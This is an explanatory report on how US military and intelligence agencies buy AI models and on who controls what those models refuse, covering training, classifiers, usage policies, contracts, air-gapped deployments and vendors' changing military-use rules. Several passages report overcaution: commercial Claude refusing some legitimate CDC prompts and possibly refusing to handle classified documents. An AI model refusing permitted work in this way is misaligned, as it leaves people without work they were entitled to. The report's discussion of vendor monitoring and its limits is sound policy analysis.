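# How militaries and intelligence agencies obtain AI models and decide what those models will refuse

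## What decides how a model behaves on a military network

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use the same kind of large language model that companies sell to the public. These programs learn patterns from large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents, write software and, with access to other programs, carry out tasks. In 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September of that year) made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026). Anthropic's public statement lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of its model, Claude.

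AI vendors train their models to decline some requests, which is known as refusal, and publish usage policies that set out what customers may do. They designed most of these limits for the public, and a member of the public rarely has a good reason to ask how many people a given bomb would kill in a market square. A military planner may need that estimate to decide whether to call off a strike.

Whether the planner gets an answer depends partly on the vendor's published rules, but more on where the model runs, who built the software around it and what the contract lets each side decide. Much of the record is secret. The public part includes regulations, court evidence, contract excerpts, company statements and press reports, which are not equally reliable.

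### The layers of control

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public account of the controls on a military model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the ruling on August 27 in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Its technical facts rest on evidence that Anthropic filed and the government did not rebut. The court counted three protections on the commercial version of Claude: training, real-time safeguards and the usage policy. In practice, the instructions that an application gives the model and the contract itself also matter.

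Most refusals come from training. After a model has learned from text, the vendor trains it further by rewarding some kinds of answer and discouraging others. This gives the model a tendency to refuse certain requests. The tendency is spread across billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, so there is no list of forbidden topics that an engineer could edit. Changing it requires retraining the model, which the vendor normally does. Claude is not updated the way ordinary software is, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. Anyone who can send the model requests can at least partly check whether the training worked. Before each new Claude model goes into operational use, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.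 The court also accepted that models sometimes respond in ways their trainers did not intend, so a model may answer a request it was trained to refuse or refuse one it was trained to answer.

System instructions are text that an application places ahead of the user's request. They might describe the user's job, set the format of the answer or name subjects to avoid. Whoever builds the application writes them and can change them in minutes. The vendor builds its own chat product, but an agency or a contractor builds most military software. Instructions can change a model's behavior only within the limits set by its training. Telling a model that its users are weapons analysts may make it answer more fully, or may make no difference. The people who run the application can check whether it does, but the vendor can check only if it runs the service.

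A classifier is a separate program that scores a request or an answer for risk and may block it. Classifiers are part of the safety stack, the software that a vendor runs around a model to detect or stop uses the vendor does not allow. Whoever controls the servers also controls the classifiers, unless the contract provides otherwise. The safeguards on commercial Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version that Anthropic trains for national security users, has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's behaviour.

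The vendor writes the usage policy and can offer different customers different versions. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* that Anthropic's policy has an addendum for military and intelligence work. The court found that by January 2026, the version for the companies that delivered Claude to the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. People in this field call those two bans red lines, the few uses a vendor will not permit whatever else it concedes. The court described the policy as a purely contractual limit, with Anthropic having no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model.

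The contract gives the usage policy its legal force, and the parties can change it only by agreement. It can include all or part of the vendor's policy, or replace it with an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use the model for anything the law permits. It can also specify who runs the classifiers and who may read the logs. Outsiders usually see at most a few paragraphs of the contract.

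### Where the model runs

In a vendor's ordinary **commercial service**, the model runs on servers that the vendor operates or rents, and customers reach it over the internet. The vendor can change every technical layer, so it can tighten a classifier overnight, replace the model or close an account.

An **accredited government cloud** is a commercial data service that has passed a security review for official data. The Pentagon sorts these services by Impact Level, under rules its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) set out in the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025). Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or government policy requires officials to protect. Level 5 covers unclassified information that needs stronger protection, including data from national security systems. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. DISA first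 authorises a cloud service for a given level, and then an official from the military user's side accepts the risk of running a particular system on it. Claude received authorisation for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025.

This review concerns leaks, tampering and outages. The levels depend on how sensitive the data is and how much harm would result if it were leaked, corrupted or lost. They don't affect what a model will refuse, so a model approved at Level 5 may be just as cautious as the consumer version.

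Moving a model to a cloud provider changes who can monitor its use. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from many vendors through a service named Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that vendors cannot enter the accounts where their models run. A later document, AWS's *Data retention*, says that the vendors of a few models, including Claude Fable 5.2, require human review as a condition of access. For those models, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its own staff may read them, but the vendor does not receive them. These are AWS's general terms, and its contracts for government regions may differ.

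Most classified work happens on **air-gapped networks**, which have no connection to the public internet. At Impact Level 6, DISA's level for Secret information, the cloud provider must use infrastructure wholly separate from its other customers', and users connect through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for that information. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes one such cloud, Azure Government Secret, which cleared US citizens operate. DISA's levels stop at Secret, and the intelligence agencies offer their own clouds for anything above that, including Top Secret.

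A vendor cannot monitor a model after delivering it to such a network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's role in deployments on Pentagon systems ends when it provides the model to the department or to a main contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot view prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model, and the model does not change by itself. Anthropic's lack of access is among the better-tested facts in the field because the government had an interest in proving the opposite. It had justified excluding Anthropic partly by the danger that the company might disable Claude during an operation, and it later backed away from that claim.

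In the last arrangement, **the customer holds the weights**. Either a military downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can obtain, run and retrain without the vendor's involvement, or a vendor hands over the weights with permission to modify them. The customer can then remove refusals or add new ones through training. It also writes the system instructions and decides whether to run classifiers. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the vendor has no technical control over the model.

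In both of these last two cases the model runs where the vendor can't access it, but the cases differ in who may alter the model. The Pentagon can query a closed model on a classified network as often as it likes, but it has no right to retrain the model unless the contract grants one.

### How the military buys a model, and on whose terms

A military can buy a model directly from the vendor, as the Pentagon did in July 2025 when its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement. It can add a model to the computing it already rents from a cloud provider. Or it can buy from an integrator, a contractor such as Palantir that builds a vendor's model into a larger system. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. A person interviewed by Scientific American described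 Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment, with no connection that would let it issue a weapon command.

When the Pentagon gets a model through an integrator, the vendor has a commercial agreement with the integrator, and the integrator has a separate contract with the Pentagon. The terms of the two may differ. Tillipman points out that any agreement the vendor has directly with the government may therefore not determine how people in the field use the model.

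A software company's standard terms can bind the Pentagon because federal procurement rules favour commercial products. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) traces this preference to 1994, when Congress told agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable to avoid the cost and delay of developing their own. The brief advocates for Anthropic's side, but the preference is also clear in the regulations. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the current text of Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR, the main rulebook for federal contracts), agencies must buy commercial products when these meet their needs. They must accept commercial software under the vendor's customary public licence, provided the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. They generally may not require a vendor to grant further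 rights, such as the right to modify the software, unless both sides agree.

The Pentagon's own supplement has the same rule and the same two exceptions. *227.7202-1 Policy* prescribes the customary licence unless it conflicts with federal procurement law or does not meet users' needs. Under *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation*, the government has "only the rights specified in the license" and must negotiate for any others it needs. Procurement law was recently rewritten, but the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, in force since February 1, 2026, still refers contracting officers to the policy.

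So a vendor's usage policy normally comes with the licence, and any bargaining starts from there. Under the exceptions, the Pentagon need not accept a licence that doesn't meet its users' needs. It may ask for better terms, which often means paying more, or buy elsewhere. But it may not accept the standard licence and then ignore the clauses it dislikes.

An agency's room to negotiate depends on how it buys the AI, as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology. When an AI feature comes as an upgrade to an office-software licence, changing its terms means reopening the whole enterprise deal, so the vendor's defaults tend to stay. An agency that orders from the central schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, inherits the terms the GSA negotiated and can change little. Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation lets an agency negotiate tailored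 terms on nearly everything, but buyers in a hurry avoid it because it is slow.

The Pentagon uses "other transaction" agreements, which are contracts outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, for research, prototypes and some production. The four $200 million agreements of 2025 were of this type. No default rule favours either the vendor's customary licence or the government, so the parties negotiate the terms, which might give the military broad rights or let the vendor impose firm restrictions. They also have to set their own procedure for disputes, because the Contract Disputes Act, which covers ordinary federal contracts, does not apply.

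### An analyst asks about a bomb

Suppose an analyst at a military headquarters asks an application built on a language model what a certain bomb would do to a bridge and to the people in the houses beside it.

In a commercial service, the application first adds its system instructions. A classifier may then score the question and block it. If the question gets through, the model answers or refuses according to its training, and a classifier may check the answer. A refusal is quite likely at one of these steps, because the vendor can't easily tell the analyst from any stranger asking about explosives and casualties. Similarly, in 2025 the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

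The analyst's question appears to be allowed under the public military terms. It involves neither mass surveillance nor a weapon acting without a human, and Anthropic says the Pentagon uses Claude for simulation and operational planning. A model's training can therefore lead it to decline a question that the usage policy allows. This gives vendors a reason to train separate government versions.

| Layer | Vendor's commercial service | Accredited government cloud | Air-gapped network | Weights held by the customer |
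|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | May refuse | May refuse; less likely with a version trained for government | Same as in the government cloud, until the vendor supplies a new model | May refuse until the customer retrains it |
| System instructions | May stop it; the vendor or the customer writes them | May stop it; the agency or integrator writes them | May stop it; the agency or integrator writes them | May stop it; the customer writes them |
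| Classifiers | Can block it at once | Can block it if the vendor or cloud provider runs blocking classifiers | Claude Gov's monitor records a score and cannot block | Only if the customer installs them |
| Usage policy and contract | Cannot stop the request; the vendor can close the account later | Cannot stop the request; the vendor can claim a breach if it learns of one | Cannot stop the request; the vendor is unlikely to learn of a breach | Cannot stop the request; a licence may apply |
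| Who would know | The customer, and the vendor through its safeguards | The customer, sometimes the cloud provider; the vendor only if the contract gives it monitoring | The customer and whoever it lets read the logs | The customer |

If the same question were asked, word for word, but the answer went straight into the control software of a weapon that picks its own targets, the use would cross one of Anthropic's red lines. The model and any classifier would still receive the same text as before, so no technical layer could detect the difference unless the application revealed where the answer was going. Only the contract would forbid this use, and on an air-gapped network the vendor would not find out about it.

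### Limits on paper and limits in software

To enforce a contractual limit, somebody has to notice the forbidden use, tell the vendor, and persuade the other side or a judge that it broke the agreement. On a network the vendor cannot see, this may fail at the first step. Even if the vendor learns of a breach, perhaps from a newspaper or an integrator's employee, its remedies are weak. Under an ordinary federal contract, Tillipman writes, a contractor must typically keep performing during a dispute and seek relief afterwards, usually in money. Under an "other transaction," it has whatever remedies it negotiated. It may be able to terminate, but that means withdrawing the model from every use to object to one that has already happened. And since Anthropic cannot shut down a model it has delivered to the Pentagon, ending the agreement would not by itself stop the model from running.

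Written limits still have some value. If a contract repeats a legal restriction, the vendor could sue for breach of contract when the government violates it, even though it probably could not sue over the constitutional rights of the people under surveillance. A written ban also gives government lawyers grounds for advising against a project, though outsiders can't tell how often that happens on classified programmes.

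A technical limit works without anyone having to notice a violation. If a classifier blocks a request, the analyst gets no answer, whatever the contract permits. OpenAI says it relies on this in its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, under which its models run only in the cloud and the company keeps full discretion over the safety stack. The published part of that contract also allows use for all lawful purposes. If a classifier blocks something lawful, the two terms conflict, and the language that would settle which one prevails has not been published, as Tillipman observes in Washington Technology. Technical limits also respond to words and patterns, so they can block a planner who is trying to spare the houses by a bridge and allow the identical question from someone with a worse purpose.

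On an air-gapped network like the ones where Claude Gov runs, the vendor's only working technical limits are those it trained into the model before delivery. If the model refuses too much or too little, the vendor finds out only when the customer tells it. To fix the problem, the vendor has to train another model, which the Pentagon will test before deciding whether to use it.

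## How AI companies' published rules on military use changed, 2018 to early 2025

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each loosened their published rules on military and intelligence work. OpenAI deleted a ban, Anthropic allowed itself to make exceptions for selected agencies, Meta kept its ban but waived it in an announcement, and Google replaced specific promises with a general principle. How much each company could still enforce depended on which change it had made.

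The policy edits didn't change the models' training, so a model that had been refusing a question about munitions would probably still have refused it immediately after an edit.

### Google's principles after Project Maven, 2018

The oldest of these rules, Google's AI principles, grew out of employee protests over Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to help identify objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition asking the company to drop the contract, and at least 13 resigned, according to TechSpot. Google decided not to renew it. The company published the principles days after confirming that decision, according to *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, an Associated Press report carried by CBS News.

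Google set out seven objectives for its AI work, such as avoiding unfair bias, and then four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, though where there was a material risk of harm Google could go ahead if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks"
- weapons and other technologies with a "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping to injure them
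- technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

In Google's 2018 list of AI applications it would not pursue, only the item on overall harm let the company weigh benefits against risks. The others were flat refusals, but they depended on terms that Google did not define. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) fairly described the pledge as vague. Google never named the surveillance norms it had in mind, and it is unclear whether the weapons item would have ruled out Project Maven itself. Injury is not the main purpose of software that labels objects in a video, but the labels can help someone aim a weapon.

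In the same post, Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The principles also differed from a usage policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of 30 developers, uses that term for restrictions that legally bind users because they are part of the terms of service or the model's licence. Google's principles instead described what Google itself would design and deploy. The company called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products, and it alone judged whether it had met them.

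Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had made stricter promises. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that the 2014 agreement to sell the laboratory to Google barred any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology, according to *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an essay by Turner, a former DeepMind researcher. The agreement is not public. In 2018 DeepMind also publicly pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

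### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare", January 2024

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The replacement banned using the service to harm oneself or others, gave "develop or use weapons" as the example, and left out "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the change, and screenshots of both versions in The Decoder confirm that the phrase was removed.

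OpenAI did not announce the deletion. Its changelog entry for that day describes an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". The change was easy to miss, even for someone recording changes to companies' terms. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), an entry for a public archive of such terms, described the new universal list as the existing restrictions, rephrased and with more examples. It did not mention the military.

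When The Intercept asked about the change, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix gave two reasons. He said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI later told The Washington Times (2024) that the old wording had left it unclear whether "military" ruled out such projects.

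Felix said the policy banned any use of OpenAI's technology, "including by the military", to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. He would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. As written, the new policy allowed some military uses that the old one had banned, such as an officer using ChatGPT to draft a procurement order.

Some officers probably broke OpenAI's clear ban on military use before the company removed it. The Intercept found custom chatbots on OpenAI's service which suggested that US military personnel were already using the service for paperwork. OpenAI may never have enforced the ban, and in 2023 it was unwilling to tell the same outlet whether it would. Later in 2024, OpenAI published a fuller case for national security work, which listed DARPA, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the US Agency for International Development as partners.

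### Anthropic's exceptions for selected agencies, June 2024

Anthropic kept its general restrictions but, in *Expanding Access to Claude for Government* (June 2024), announced contractual exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies". These agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and give early warning of military activity. The general policy's other restrictions, including those on disinformation and weapons, still applied to them. Anthropic's reason was that terms written for the public do not fit governments' distinct missions and legal powers.

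Anthropic's usage policy lets the company sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms and has an April 2026 copy of the clause, points out that the public cannot find out which exceptions Anthropic has granted.

Exceptions of this kind can grow without any change to the public clause. In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic planned to widen its national security terms in four ways, including letting customers such as the Pentagon conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop. Until then, these customers had used Claude for tasks like analysing cyber threats. The report appears to have been right, since the federal court in Anthropic's lawsuit later found that by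 January 2026 the terms for Claude on Pentagon systems allowed offensive cyber operations.

### Meta waives its own ban, November 2024

Meta released its Llama models as open weights, so it sets rules for users through a licence and an attached acceptable use policy. The policy bans using the models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and for espionage. On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to companies that support them, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril.

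Meta told reporters that it was making an exception to its policy and that the exception would extend to close US allies such as Britain and Australia. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, justified the exception in a public post, arguing that it was in the interest of the United States and other democracies for American open models to do better than those from China and elsewhere.

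Meta left the wording of the ban unchanged, so anyone who downloaded Llama the next day accepted the same terms. Those terms did not indicate that Lockheed Martin was exempt.

### Google drops the weapons and surveillance pledges, February 2025

In 2024, Google's *AI Principles* still listed four kinds of AI use that the company refused to pursue. On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the principles and dropped the list, explaining the change partway through a post about its annual report, *Responsible AI*. The company argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. Google thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security", among other aims.

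The replacement, also titled *AI Principles*, has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It has no list of things Google will not do, but it keeps parts of two items from the old list. Google will develop AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", which is close to the old test for overall harm. It also promises human oversight to keep its work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The refusals to build weapons and certain surveillance tools are gone. If Google finds the benefits large enough, it can now take on a weapons project that it would have had to turn down in 2024.

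Ten days later Hassabis, whom Turner names as a co-author of the post, defended the change in an Axios interview, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons but noted that some countries were building them.

### What each kind of change left enforceable

| Change | Kind | What binds customers afterwards | What outsiders cannot see |
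|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | A ban deleted | The remaining bans on weapons and harm | How OpenAI reads "harm" when the customer is a military |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | An exception for selected customers | The general policy; for selected agencies, their contracts as well | Which agencies have exceptions, and the full terms |
| Meta, November 2024 | A waiver outside the public text | The military ban, for everyone without a waiver | From the licence alone, that waivers exist |
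| Google, February 2025 | Restrictions replaced by a general principle | Google's product terms and individual contracts, not the principles | How Google weighs benefits against risks |

OpenAI dropped its ban on military customers but kept its ban on weapons work, which is harder to enforce. A vendor can often identify a military customer from an email address or billing record. To enforce a ban on weapons work, it has to know what the customer is making, which may not be clear from the text of a request.

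Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the narrower wording might also let OpenAI support the infrastructure of military operations, as long as the work was not weapons development, narrowly defined. She thought it would be disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command and control systems around it.

Anthropic's approach gives a vendor more to enforce, because an agency with an exception has signed specific terms and Anthropic could in principle claim a breach of them. The general policy still binds everyone else. But Anthropic alone decides whether an exception is safe enough, and the public policy doesn't show which of its bans a given agency has agreed to.

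Meta's waiver has a similar legal effect to Anthropic's exceptions but involves less disclosure, since Anthropic's policy at least states that exceptions are possible. Meta also had less power to enforce its ban on anyone else, because anyone who already has the weights can ignore the licence. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model without permission.

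Google's principles don't bind its customers. Neither did the 2018 list, so Google lost no legal power over buyers when it made the change. But employees and outsiders can no longer compare a proposed weapons contract with a plain sentence in the 2018 list and ask the company to explain itself. They now have to argue about whether the contract's benefits outweigh its harms, usually without the facts that Google has.

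### The companies' reasons and the critics' objections

The companies' main argument for military work is that democracies need AI to defend themselves and defeat their autocratic adversaries. Anthropic's chief executive put it most directly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI for this purpose. If this is right, a vendor that refuses all military work weakens the states it would most want to protect, while armies elsewhere use whatever models they can get.

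This justifies some military work, but it does less to justify the particular edits that Google and OpenAI made. Hassabis told Axios that Google could help defend against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks, but Google had expressly allowed cybersecurity work in 2018, and its four refusals did not rule out biological defence. His other reasons are hard to reconcile. He said that large language models had become a commodity, with many Chinese, Western and open models available, but also that Google had a duty to help where it was "uniquely suited". If many models would do, the military could have managed without Google's. OpenAI's worry about DARPA reflected a real ambiguity in its text, but a written exception for defensive cybersecurity would have resolved it. Anthropic wrote an exception of this kind for intelligence analysis five months later.

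Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new policy emphasised flexibility and legal compliance over safety, and that much weapons development and warfare is lawful. She added that language models were biased and often wrong, so using them in war would harm civilians. That criticism concerned the models of early 2024 and carries less weight as models become more accurate. Her point about lawfulness applies however good the models are, and the same issue arose in the 2026 dispute over "all lawful uses" clauses. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, questioned the timing of the change, given the use of AI systems for targeting in Gaza, and found the remaining language too vague to show how OpenAI would enforce it.

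Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned Google's reversal, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Inside the company, Turner challenged Hassabis's claim, made in an interview after the update, that Google's principles had not changed. Turner pointed out that Hassabis had announced the changes himself, so his two statements could not both be true. The wording supports Turner. Hassabis may have meant that Google's intentions were the same, but outsiders can check only a company's text.

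Employees have also had less success than in 2018, when the Maven protest ended a contract. Turner spent months trying to stop Google from signing a classified agreement with the Pentagon, but Google signed it in April 2026. In posts on X reported by Fortune (2026), he said Google had accepted that it could not veto uses and would modify safety filters at the government's request. He left in June. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who quit in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel.

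### The public texts in late 2026

OpenAI has changed its policy the most since then. By October 2025, its *Usage policies* barred national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval". The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on November 20, 2026, and extends this requirement to law enforcement. It bans the development, procurement and use of weapons, including conventional ones. It also allows OpenAI to grant specific partners "case-by-case exceptions", which may require written terms and apply only to the approved use. After an earlier deletion, OpenAI's policy now roughly matches the arrangement that Anthropic adopted in 2024. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that existing agreements continue to apply.

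OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships, published in July 2026, set limits that even approved customers must respect. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, decisions on the use of force without appropriate human judgement, or attempts to evade the law or oversight. The principles do not rule out offensive military operations or work on targeting, though systems that automate much of the targeting process need closer review. They also do not require a person to decide each action a weapon takes, as long as people make informed decisions about matters such as the type of target, the area and the duration.

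This differs greatly from Felix's assurance in January 2024 that no military could use the technology to injure people. OpenAI acknowledges "an evolution in our approach" and attributes it to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and the threats that countries face. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the principles also cover OpenAI's existing work for the Pentagon, which is under a separate contract.

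Google said in its February 2026 responsibility report that its 2025 principles continued to guide its work. Meta's April 2025 policy for Llama 4 still banned military use and did not mention the waiver.

Anthropic's clause on government customers was still in place in June 2026, when ConductAtlas' *Governmental Customer Contract Carve-Out* listed it as unique among the 343 platforms the service tracks. OpenAI's November policy now has a close equivalent. At both companies, the terms that matter most to a military user are in contracts that their published policies mention but do not reproduce.

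## Models supplied for classified networks, 2024 and 2025

Even when an exception in a usage policy lets an agency use a model, a cloud provider has to host the model on a classified network and security officials have to approve it before the agency can use it there. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude both became available on classified networks from 2024 onwards. Far more is public about Claude, because Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026 and both sides had to describe the arrangement to judges.

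### The first deployments

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had set up GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no connection to the internet. Microsoft said the model could read the files analysts gave it but would not learn from them, so secret material would not resurface in later answers. The agencies still had to test and accredit the service.

In June 2024, Anthropic placed two commercial models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, in the marketplace that Amazon Web Services runs for the US intelligence community. At the same time, it announced its policy exceptions for selected agencies. The exceptions could allow an analyst to ask about a foreign army's movements, but the models presumably still had the refusals Anthropic had trained into them for the public.

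Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced a joint offering for intelligence and defence agencies that November. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), partnerships with national security contractors brought Claude into the classified systems of the Pentagon and other agencies. Officials used it to process complex data quickly, identify trends and review documents.

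Anthropic said in a 2026 statement that it had supported American forces since June 2024, five months before the Palantir announcement. Military users may have reached Claude through Amazon first, or the work with Palantir may have started before the announcement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found only that defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024.

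Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company (a developer of the most advanced models) to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's service, unless the claim covers only companies that deploy their own models, or only services that had already passed accreditation. Claude was reportedly still the only frontier model on the Pentagon's own classified systems in early 2026, a claim Anthropic took from a New York Times report.

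Anthropic itself also needed a clearance to support classified projects. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets Pentagon contractors, spent 18 months reviewing the company before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic's usage restrictions were in force when the agency granted it. Claude's June 2025 authorisation for Impact Levels 4 and 5 was separate, since those levels cover only unclassified data.

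### The $200 million agreements

The Pentagon's direct agreements with the vendors came later and have so far involved much less money than the headline figure. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the first award, to OpenAI, in June 2025 and, as DefenseScoop reported, added Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. People often date all four to July because the office announced them together on July 14.

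HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, reproduces the award notices. Its entry for OpenAI, *HQ08832590012*, gives a start date of June 16, the day OpenAI launched a programme to consolidate its government work (OpenAI, 2025). The notice describes a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" worth $200 million. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at signing, about 1% of that value.

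HigherGov shows the same contract type and value for Anthropic and Google. Its fourth notice has matching terms but names AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. The Pentagon announced xAI as the fourth company and the agreement numbers run in sequence, so xAI almost certainly contracted through AIQ Phase.

The $200 million was a ceiling that the Pentagon did not promise to reach. Google's announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), called the award a "$200 million-ceiling contract", and Anthropic's described a two-year prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov's entry for OpenAI's agreement still showed only about $2 million committed. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded potential value by one dollar. The entry would not include spending under other contracts,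 so it does not show how much the Pentagon paid for OpenAI's models overall.

The notices describe the work in one sentence, as prototypes for "critical national security challenges" in warfighting and in the department's administration. CDAO (2025) adds that the companies would help develop agentic workflows, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps. Anthropic says its agreement involved finding and developing uses for Claude and eventually designing a prototype service for the Pentagon. None of these public descriptions sets out what the models may be used for.

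Claude reached classified networks through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, not through these agreements. The Pentagon had been using a tailored version this way since March 2025. When CDAO announced the awards, it listed systems that already gave staff access to commercial models, including an Army workspace run on Ask Sage's software, the data platform Advana, and Maven Smart System, the Palantir product that carried Claude. A vendor could therefore lose its $200 million agreement while its model kept running inside another company's product.

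### How Claude Gov differs from Claude

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, about three months after the Pentagon began using it. Agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed the models, and only people working in classified environments had access.

Anthropic says it built the models using feedback from these agencies. It says they refuse less when handling classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. Anthropic later told the court that Claude Gov was also less prone to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis.

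An agency might want a separate model for classified material. If an analyst asks for a summary of a report stamped "Secret", a model trained for the public could sensibly refuse, because the stamp suggests that someone leaked the document. But nearly every document on a classified network has such a stamp. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case before the federal appeals court in Washington, confirms that the standard models may refuse to work with this material. The company calls Claude Gov a fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model that it trained further on narrower material. It has not given details of that training, and its announcement has no figures for how much less the models refuse.

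Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. The results could still have differed, since Anthropic wanted Claude Gov to answer some questions that the commercial model declines.

Anthropic also says that it neither developed nor tested Claude Gov for lethal autonomous warfare. This is weaker than training the model to refuse such work, because an unprepared model may still attempt it and do it badly. The usage policy is only a contractual limit and does not guarantee that Claude Gov would recognise and decline a forbidden use.

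Claude Gov is easily confused with Claude for Government, a different product. In August 2025 the General Services Administration agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. The court wrote in its order that this deal covered Claude Gov, but GSA (2025) listed the products as Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, so the court seems to have confused the two. According to an Anthropic support page, Claude for Government receives the company's latest commercial models. A civilian agency that took the $1 offer would have received a model with commercial training, in an application approved for sensitive but unclassified data.

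### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

The prompts that the commercial version of Claude refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 are not public. The agency's work involves dangerous pathogens, and vendors make their commercial models cautious about that subject.

Anthropic has sworn that it worked promptly with its partners and the government to fix the problem once it learned of it. The repair took some time, and in an email to the Pentagon sent between December 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic wrote that the issue was "now almost resolved".

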